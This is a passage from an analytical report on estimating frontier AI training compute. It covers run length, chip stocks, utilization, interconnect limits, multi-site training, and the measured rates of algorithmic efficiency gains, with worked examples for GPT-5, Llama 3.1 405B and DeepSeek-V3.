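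A simple model gives an idea of the best length. Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date and must settle on its chips and methods when the run begins. Each month of waiting brings more chips and better methods but leaves one month less to use them. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T yields effective compute in proportion to

T × e^(−gT)

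This is largest when T = 1/g. If hardware progress alone gives a doubling every seven months, g is about 0.10 per month and the best run length would be ten months. Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold yearly gain from better methods adds 0.15 to g and shortens the best length to four months, about the middle of the range for GPT-4.5. The best length would be about five months with the lowest estimate of that gain, threefold, and a little over two months with the highest, 60-fold.

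A run that misses the best length loses fairly little effective compute. One half as long yields 82% as much, and one twice as long yields 74%. Developers can therefore shorten a run considerably to meet a release date or beat a competitor. They can also add chips partway through, or change methods between pretraining and post-training, in which case a long run loses less than it does in the model. An outsider who assumes a run lasts 90 days, as in the earlier examples, could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

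### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI had many more chips when it trained GPT-5. OpenAI's stock grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for GPT-5 is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the true figure is probably below 10^26. Published estimates for GPT-4.5 conflict, but the middle of the ranges for its chips and duration gives about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, or five times the estimate for GPT-5.

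At the same utilization, the 386,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the start of 2025 could have performed 5 × 10^25 FLOP in less than four days, and 1.2 × 10^27 in 90 days. Someone who knew OpenAI's chip stock exactly, and assumed that all of it would be used for three months to train the next flagship model, would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of 24. Counting the chips that arrived during 2025 would have made the error larger.

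Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the arrival of reasoning training, the technique behind o1. With this technique, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, which was typically about 100 times larger. In Epoch AI's example, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and varies with the test.

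This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. The new kind of post-training needs high-quality tasks, which take time to design, and a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at programming, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run for users, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model first and then made a smaller one from it.

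The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The extra chips contributed to GPT-5 mostly through work that isn't counted in its training compute.

GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of using about 100 times as much compute for each full generation as for the one before, but it was less unusual among leading models in general. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 17-fold from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. A forecaster who assumed that the best models' compute would grow in step with the chips would have greatly overestimated it.

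Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It argued that developers had been able to expand post-training without adding much to total compute only because post-training started so small. By one estimate, they could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that begins at 1% of pretraining compute would equal pretraining after eight months, and further increases would add noticeably to the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. But Epoch AI said developers might run short of good text for pretraining or suitable tasks for reinforcement learning.

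OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the release alone doesn't show whether a prediction about training compute was right. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. This suggests that a leading developer didn't need to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 did.

### The error when only the total is known

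OpenAI's two runs show roughly how much the size of a run can vary for a given stock of chips. GPT-4.5's run used the equivalent of about 86,000 H100s for 90 days. If OpenAI's stock grew at a steady rate during 2024, it had about 210,000 H100-equivalents in July, so the run used the equivalent of 40% of them for 90 days. GPT-5's estimated compute corresponds to only 16,000 H100s for 90 days, which is 4% of OpenAI's stock at the start of 2025, or 2% of the roughly 820,000 it had by the middle of the year. The share used for the flagship model therefore fell by a factor of 10 to 20 within about a year, or by a factor of 5 to 10 if GPT-5 took 10^26 FLOP, twice the median estimate.

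If only a company's total chip count is known, a reasonable guess is therefore that its largest run uses 9% of its chips for 90 days. This guess could be off by a factor of 4 to 5 in either direction, which gives a range of 2% to 40% of the chips. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its largest run would take between 1.1 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilization. The rule is based on only two runs by one company, and other developers may well fall outside the 2% to 40% range.

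The date of the count also matters, because the stock of chips can change a lot while a model is in development. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than it spent on compute in the first half of the year.

An estimate for a country also requires a guess at the leading developer's share of the chips. If that share is between 10% and 50%, the largest run uses between 0.2% and 20% of the country's chips for 90 days, or 2% give or take a factor of ten. The true figure would be at either end only if both guesses were wrong in the same direction. With these shares, the largest run on the 890,000 H200s in CNAS's argument would use between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, far below the 2.7 × 10^27 that all of them could deliver in 90 days. The middle of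 the range, 5 × 10^25, happens to equal the estimate for GPT-5.

These shares reflect how companies have behaved while competing for customers. A government could instead pool its companies' chips, halt their experiments and cut off their users for three months to train a single model. CNAS's claim is about what China could do, so the whole stock is relevant as an upper limit. A forecast of what Chinese developers will train has to use the much smaller shares. To get near the upper limit, a government would have to make chips in many data centers work together on one model, over connections much slower than those inside a single building.

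## Utilization and interconnect: how much of the peak speed a run achieves

The examples so far mostly use a training speed of 40% of the chips' peak. That is a fair guess for pretraining by an experienced developer in one data center, a worse one for reinforcement learning, and a much worse one for all of a company's chips taken together.

### What utilization measures

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters once. Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU) in full, compares the arithmetic that the batch requires with the arithmetic that the chips could have done in the same time. NVIDIA gives the formula in the instructions for a benchmark:

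utilization = FLOP required by the batch ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Only operations that the model requires count as useful. To save memory, developers sometimes delete intermediate results and calculate them again later, which keeps the chips busy without raising utilization.

Two developers can report different utilizations for the same run if they count its operations differently. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.99 × 10^16 FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16, or 9% more, because it includes the operations that relate each token to the others.

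The choice of peak speed matters more. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak is at only 20% of its 8-bit peak, so the estimator has to multiply each percentage by the matching speed. The error can be even larger for older chips. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's special matrix circuits. Those two unknowns alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

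### Where the rest of the speed goes

Some of the loss occurs inside each chip. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) points out that an H100 can do about 10^15 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers per second but can read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes from its memory in that time. The arithmetic units therefore stay busy only if the chip uses each byte about 300 times. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Large matrices meet this condition easily because each number is used in many multiplications, but square matrices with fewer than about 900 rows do not. Dividing a run among more chips leaves each with smaller matrices, so the speed of reading from memory becomes more of a problem as the run grows.

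Chips also wait for each other, and for how long depends on how the developer divides the work. There are three main methods:

- In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. At the end of the step, the groups add up the changes they have calculated, so that all copies stay identical.
- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the matrices of every layer of the model. They have to combine their partial results within each layer before the next calculation can start.
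- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold successive layers and pass their results down the line.

Meta used all three for Llama 3.1 405B. Eight chips shared each layer, 16 such groups in a line held the whole model, and 128 copies of the model worked side by side, which makes 16,384 chips. A step covered about 16.8 million tokens and, at the speed Meta reports, took six to seven seconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give an idea of how much data each chip had to receive in that time, at two bytes per number:

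| Method | Data received per chip and step | When |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | about 13 GB | around the end of the step, partly during other calculations |
| Tensor parallelism | about 120 GB | in every layer, with the next calculation waiting |
| Pipeline parallelism | about 1 GB | between one group of layers and the next |

The formulas describe a simplified model, and the real traffic was probably higher, but they still explain how developers arrange their chips. An H100 can receive about 450 gigabytes per second from the seven others in its server, so the tensor-parallel traffic takes about a quarter of a second. The links between Meta's servers carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, so the same traffic would take 2.4 seconds over them, more than a third of the step. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism within the server and used the slower network for the rest of the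 traffic.

Even in one building, the links between chips have less capacity over longer distances. Meta's paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes the cluster as eight blocks of 3,072 chips. Every chip could communicate at full speed within its block, but the links between blocks had only a seventh of the capacity needed for full speed.

Fast links also seem to affect what customers will pay. In November 2026 Elon Musk said that rental prices were falling for deployments of up to about 5,000 chips and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Cluster size may explain part of the difference.

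Pipelines lose time in another way. The last chips in the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them, and the first chips run out of work before the last have finished. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into pieces that follow one another down the line. With N stages and m pieces, the idle share is

(N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the chips would be idle 94% of the time if the batch were undivided, 48% if it were split into 16 pieces, and 32% if it were split into 32. Meta reduced the idle time further by giving each chip several separate sets of layers, so that every piece passes down the line several times. With eight passes and 16 pieces, the formula gives an idle time of 10%. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they need more memory.

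### Llama 3.1 405B, from single steps to the whole run

Meta published enough about this 2024 run for readers to calculate its utilization in two independent ways. In its paper, Meta reports utilization of 43% of the 16-bit peak with 8,192 chips, 41% with 16,384, and 38% in a late stage with much longer texts. The drop from 43% to 41% came from the pipeline. Meta doubled the number of chips but kept the batch size the same, so each copy of the model had 16 texts to work on instead of 32.

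These percentages apply only while training is running, and Meta's run often stopped. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. It had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance. It traced about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty H100s and their memory were the most common causes, well ahead of network switches and cables, which caused 35 interruptions. All the chips work on the same step, so one failure can stop the whole run. A chip that has merely become slow can hold up thousands of others, and is harder to find. Midday heat also changed the chips' speed by 1–2%.

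Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, so the 466 interruptions took up at most 17 minutes each on average. Software handled all but three of them without significant help from engineers.

The other way to calculate utilization uses the totals. Meta reports in the model's documentation that training took 30.84 million H100-hours, and its paper gives the compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, the chips could have performed

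30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

so utilization over the whole run was about 35%. This fits the other figures reasonably well, since 41% during 90% of the time makes 37%. The remaining gap may be a matter of counting. The compute total appears to use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token, and including the operations that the rule leaves out, as NVIDIA does, would raise 35% to about 38%.

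Estimators need the utilization for the whole run, because the chip formula multiplies by all the seconds between the run's start and end. Using the reported 41% instead of 35% would overestimate the compute by 17%, which is small compared with the other errors in this calculation. Another easy mistake is to divide by the 39.3 million H100-hours in Meta's documentation, which cover all three sizes of Llama 3.1 and would give a utilization of 27%.

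Llama's 35% utilization is within the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. For the cluster of 100,000 H100s, that range gives 2.3 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the usual assumption of 40% would be wrong by a factor of 1.3 at most. When utilization is the only number an estimator has to assume, Epoch AI gives the result its highest confidence rating, which allows for an error of a factor of three.

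### The 11% at xAI

In spring 2026, the technology news site The Information reported a far lower utilization of about 11% in recent weeks at xAI (now SpaceXAI), which had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. The figure came from a person who had seen it in an internal memo. A researcher at a competitor called it appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's rivals found it hard to get above 40%. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes a memo in which xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, called the training performance "embarrassingly low". The company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

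At 11%, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform much less computation in its 90 days:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.11 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP

At 40% utilization, the result was 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the model at 40% but not at the lower utilization, even though the chips and the training time are the same.

But the 11% is an average across xAI's chips over some weeks, not a measurement of one training run. The Information explains that training comes in bursts, with quiet periods in which researchers study the results and decide what to do next. If the average includes idle chips, the runs themselves could have been quite efficient. For example, 27% of the chips could have been training at 40% of peak speed while the rest did nothing. The number format is also unknown. If xAI measured against the 8-bit peak, the same work would be about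 22% of the 16-bit peak.

Using such an average in the formula for a single run can count the same loss twice. The earlier estimate that a developer's largest run uses about 9% of its chips already excludes idle chips. Applying 11% utilization to 9% of xAI's chips would subtract the idle chips again, and could easily give a quarter of the true compute. The average is useful for estimating how much computing a company gets from all its chips. By that measure, xAI's 500,000 chips did as much computing as about 140,000 chips at 40% utilization.

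The episode also shows that a company can have many chips and still be unable to use them well. According to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026), by November 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, was making more than half its money by renting AI computing power to Anthropic and Google. Musk had warned engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense. A rented chip runs at the utilization the tenant achieves, so the owner's record is weak evidence of what such chips can contribute to a model.

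### Why reinforcement learning gets less out of the chips

In pretraining, chips process existing text, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its attempts, which is subject to the same memory limits as serving users. In 2025 a single attempt at a reasoning task often took 10,000 or more tokens, so memory filled up quickly.

Attempts also differ in length. If the training program waits for the longest one before it adjusts the parameters, the chips that finished early sit idle. Tasks that involve running code or searching the web add further delays while the model waits for results. Developers can have the chips start new attempts in the meantime, but the model then learns from attempts that a slightly older version of it produced, which can make training less stable.

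Developers rarely publish utilization for this stage. Prices give a rough idea of it, because serving users also involves reading and writing tokens. xAI charged five times as much for a token that its model Grok 4 wrote as for one that it read. The ratio was three for OpenAI's GPT-4o and two for GPT-4.5. If prices follow costs, a chip processes between a fifth and a half as many tokens in a given time when a model writes as when it reads. Profit margins and competition also affect prices, so this is weak evidence.

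Suppose the 100,000 H100s spend 90 days on pretraining at 40% utilization and another 90 days on reinforcement learning at a fifth of that, 8%. Pretraining then uses 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning only 6 × 10^25. Average utilization over the 180 days is 24%, so an outsider who assumed 40% throughout would overestimate the total by a factor of 1.7. Reports that a developer used "as much compute" on reinforcement learning as on pretraining are ambiguous, because they may mean equal chip-hours, as in this example, or equal FLOP.

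Newer hardware should narrow the gap, since an Nvidia GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of memory, compared with 1.1 terabytes in a server with eight H200s.

For a recent model whose mix of training stages is unknown, 20% to 50% is therefore a more realistic range for utilization than 30% to 50%. The geometric mean of the wider range is about 32%, and if the true value is in that range, it is within a factor of 1.6 of that mean. The range assumes a competent developer and a run that mostly works.

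### How large a run can get

Utilization falls as training runs grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled this mathematically and found that, for a three-month run on H100s, moving data starts to reduce utilization significantly above about 10^28 FLOP. Above about 10^31 FLOP, such a run is impossible even at low utilization, because signals take too long to pass between and within chips. They estimate that faster links can raise these limits by a factor of 100 at most.

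This is because some of the work has to happen in order. Each layer needs the results of the layer before it, and each step starts from the parameters that the last step produced. A developer with more chips can use a larger batch so that each step accomplishes more, but beyond the "critical batch size", additional text barely improves the adjustment to the parameters. One theoretical argument in the paper implies that this size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so 100 times as much compute allows a batch only about twice as large.

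The 890,000 H200s in CNAS's argument are 54 times as many chips as Meta used, and in 90 days they could deliver about 70 times as much compute. Under the sixth-root rule, the batch could only double, so the developer would have to divide each copy of the model among about 27 times as many chips, all working on the same text at the same time. This creates traffic that needs the fastest links. A larger model makes this easier because there is more to divide. The total of 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP is still below the 10^28 at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect trouble, provided that the chips share one good network.

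The critical batch size is also the least certain part of the model. If it grows faster than the sixth root, or if wider models with fewer layers work well, much larger runs are possible. The paper's other assumptions are optimistic, such as perfectly even workloads, and it predicts that real runs will do worse than its model. Known runs are well below the limit. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5 is 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about a fortieth of 10^28, and reaching 10^28 in 90 days would take 3.3 million H100s at 40% utilization.

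Failures become a problem much sooner. At the rate Meta recorded, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour of training. If each interruption still wasted 17 minutes, the run would lose more than a third of its time. Developers of larger runs therefore have to recover faster or keep training while engineers replace the faulty parts. OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a company discussion of GPT-4.5 that the run had been at the limit of what the old system could handle. He said that fault tolerance was what he would need most for the next tenfold increase.

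The same discussion shows that utilization can change a lot within one run. GPT-4.5 at first trained much more slowly than its developers had predicted, and at one point their status page showed a finish date about two years away. The engineers fixed several problems while training continued, and the speed rose sharply. An outsider who had measured utilization accurately in the first weeks would still have estimated the run's total compute poorly.

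### Training across several sites

A government that wanted to use all of a country's chips for one model would have to connect many data centers. Tensor parallelism is not feasible over such distances, because the chips would have to wait for data from distant chips in every layer. Data parallelism is much less demanding, because the sites need to exchange results only once per step.

If two sites each hold half of the copies of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each site can add up its own changes and send only the sum, which is 405 billion numbers, or 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sending this over a step of six to seven seconds requires about 1 terabit per second in each direction, the capacity of two or three of the links that connected single chips to Meta's network. The sites would need more in practice because the changes are ready only in the later part of the step, but modern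 optical fiber can carry many times as much. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber.

Developers have trained leading models this way. According to Google's technical report on Gemini (2023), the company trained its largest model, Gemini Ultra, in several data centers, using data parallelism between large groups of chips and more demanding methods within each group. Useful training took up 97% of the time, but this figure doesn't subtract the waiting within each step, so it isn't comparable with Meta's 41%. SemiAnalysis later called Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training" and excluded it when ranking xAI's Colossus 1, with about 230,000 chips, as the largest single cluster in operation. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because no single one was large enough, but Tootoonchian did not say how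 far apart the clusters were.

With slower connections, developers can let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging results. In 2024 Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips ran at about 83% of the speed they would have reached without exchanges between sites. But the run used roughly 1/600 as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and it's uncertain whether a model trained this way at a much larger scale would be as good as one trained normally.

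Distance alone would therefore probably reduce the speed a determined government gets from its chips by only a modest amount, as long as the sites are large and have good fiber connections. Other obstacles may be more serious. The sites would have different types of chips, and the slowest would hold up the rest unless engineers gave them less work. The critical batch size also limits how many copies of the model can usefully train in parallel, wherever they are.

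### DeepSeek's H800s

US export rules have restricted the interconnect speed of chips sold to China. The H800, which Nvidia designed for that market, can receive about 200 gigabytes per second from the other chips in its server, compared with 450 for the H100. In a run set up like Meta's, the 120 gigabytes of tensor traffic would take about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.26. If none of this communication overlapped with calculation, each step would take about 5% longer, or somewhat more if the formula underestimates the traffic. The restriction was therefore fairly mild for pretraining, even without workarounds.

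The Chinese developer DeepSeek avoided most of the slowdown. According to its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 (2024), it trained the model on 2,048 H800s without tensor parallelism. Each layer of the model contains 256 small subnetworks called experts, of which each token uses eight. DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. It limited each token to four servers, so that the token crossed the slow network between servers only a few times and otherwise used the faster links inside them. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data, and scheduled the work so that one part of the batch traveled while the chips processed another.

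DeepSeek's utilization in pretraining works out at about 35% of the 16-bit peak, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B over its whole run, based on 37 billion active parameters per token, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours. But DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which Meta did not, and its utilization was only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Some of the speed gained from using 8-bit numbers may have made up for time lost on communication. DeepSeek's model also has far fewer active parameters than Meta's, and models with many experts are harder to run efficiently on any chip.

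Counting an H800 as a full H100, as ChinaTalk does, therefore seems roughly right for a run of this size by a very capable team. It may be too generous for less skilled developers or much larger runs. Much of DeepSeek's engineering dealt with the network between servers, which the H800's design left unchanged, so H100 users can benefit from the same methods.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei has published utilization figures for its own chips that are higher than its software's reputation would suggest. In 2025 its researchers reported more than 50% for Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. For Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, they reported 30% on about 6,000 chips, up from about 19% before they optimized the system.

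The two results differ mainly because of the type of model. Pangu Ultra uses all its parameters for every token, so its matrices are large and the traffic between chips is regular. Most leading Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, so 30% is the better guide to the share of peak speed that Ascend chips would reach in training them. If an Nvidia cluster reaches 40% on similar work, a count in H100-equivalents overstates the training capacity of Huawei's chips by a third. The Horinger data center, estimated at 81,000 H100-equivalents, would then do the work of about 61,000 H100s.

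Even that may be optimistic for other developers, because these figures come from the chipmaker's own engineers and from runs that succeeded. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips, with a team of Huawei engineers in its offices to help, but could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

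## Adjusting for algorithmic efficiency and data

Chips, time and utilization determine how much computation goes into a model. The model's capabilities also depend on the developer's methods and data. Both have improved so quickly that a total in FLOP is a poor guide to capability unless the reader also knows when the model was trained.

Effective compute corrects for this by including the gain in efficiency since some earlier date. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. A run of 10^25 FLOP then matches one of 9 × 10^25 FLOP from two years earlier:

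10^25 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^25

If the gain is sixfold a year instead, the same run matches one of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. At the lower rate, these chips match 29,000 H100s using the methods of two years earlier, and at the higher rate they match 117,000. The two results differ by a factor of four, which doubles with every further year and already exceeds the error in most counts of Nvidia chips or in a sensible guess at utilization.

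Threefold and sixfold yearly gains from algorithms are both in common use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute. Using the sixfold gain it also cites would give 22-fold growth. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithms alone, which compounds to between 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years.

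### How researchers measure the gain

Measuring gains in algorithmic efficiency requires models whose training compute, release date and abilities are all known. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early attempt by Hernandez and Brown, who reimplemented 15 image-recognition models in 2020. They found that newer models could match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, with 44 times less compute. Epoch AI objects that this kind of result depends heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. The saving looks enormous when the target is so hard that old methods may not reach it with almost any amount of compute.

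Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted one formula to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law for loss:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues treated each year of progress as if it increased the parameters and the tokens by fixed percentages, and looked for the percentages that best matched the recorded losses. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year that is usually rounded to threefold. The 95% interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. With updated data, the interval widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year,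 according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If those with more compute also have better methods, the fit can't separate the effects of compute and methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimates. The paper's lead author calls this objection potentially devastating.

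That study measured only how well models predict text. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper of December 2025, Epoch AI and coauthors at Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. To estimate how much of such an improvement compute explains, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in the same generation differ in size but share methods and data. On average, ten times as much compute raised capability by about 0.39. Among the best models, capability rose by 0.30 a year more than their additional compute explained. Getting that 0.30 from compute alone would take about six times as much compute, hence the estimate of sixfold a year.

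This result depends on only 12 Llama models. Additional compute raised capability much less in the Llama 3.1 generation than in the two earlier generations, so the same calculation attributes more of the improvement to algorithms. The estimated algorithmic improvement is 20-fold a year with Llama 3.1 and four- or fivefold with the earlier generations. Including statistical error, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The authors suspect that the Llama 3.1 figure is inaccurate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

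Another approach is to estimate the differences between developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. Improvements shared by the whole field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5-fold a year measured between the midpoints of those parts.

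### Gains that grow with the size of the run

All these estimates apply the same yearly gain to training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with old and new methods. Their old method was the LSTM, a design that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and underlies today's leading language models, relates tokens to one another directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

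The Transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Epoch AI reports a 6.3-fold advantage at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern continued, the advantage would grow about sevenfold with every hundredfold increase in compute.

Most later refinements of the Transformer helped about equally at every size, and most individually gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, gives an expected gain of 21.7-fold, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold.

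Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. They estimate that efficiency at that scale had risen 3,360-fold since 2012, compared with Ho and colleagues' earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the same years. Within the 3,360-fold gain, the switch to the Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between parameters and training text contributed a factor of 3.7. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

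Apparently steady algorithmic progress may thus come largely from ever larger training runs getting more out of two inventions. The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline. For example, a series of growing mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but has no yearly gain relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, because it is always about twice as efficient as they are.

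The extrapolation is very long, however. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 models, and today's largest runs are thousands of times larger than those models. Larger runs also can't explain why models have kept improving recently without much growth in training compute, and Anthropic's Kaplan has written that algorithms have dominated recent gains. But the experiments give a reason not to apply a rate measured among the largest models to a small cluster, which may gain much less from the same methods.

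### Leaders and followers

The highest published rates, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, measure how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls after someone else has reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of capability, it identified the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and calculated how fast the lowest compute fell. The median across levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was 57-fold.

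The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year. But it costs more to run because it generates long reasoning before it answers, and this offsets part of the saving in training.

Followers have an advantage because they can train on text from the leader's model and they know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. The leader may also have used far more compute than necessary. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress.

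The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to distill. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can make smaller models nearly as good as the best one, but it can't produce a better one with the same 10^25 FLOP. The 60-fold rate therefore doesn't mean that a leading developer using last year's compute could now match a model trained with 60 times as much.

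Readers disputed the result in the comments under MIRI's post. One critic blamed the high rates on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which many consider inefficient for their time. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic withdrew that point but still thought the method unreliable, because its results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Newer models are also more likely to be tuned to popular benchmarks. The two still made similar forecasts. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP had scored just above 65 on the index. The author predicted that a year later 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough for a score of 65, a 20-fold reduction, and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. The author's 80% interval for the yearly rate is 2-fold to 200-fold.

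At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that core methods have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and its proper tuning. Byrnes, who has no experience in training language models, attributes much of the remaining improvement to data, distillation and engineering. This estimate conflicts less with MIRI's rate than it seems to, because MIRI counts everything that reduces the compute a follower needs, including copying.

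Byrnes also warns of double counting. Suppose a company's utilization drops from 60% to 40% when it moves to a larger cluster, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Treating this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice, because the chip formula already includes utilization. Gains from shorter number formats can also be counted twice, because these formats already raise the chips' peak speed.

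| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Run from two years earlier that 10^25 FLOP matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 7 × 10^25 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, gains shared by all developers | about 3.5-fold | 1.2 × 10^26 |
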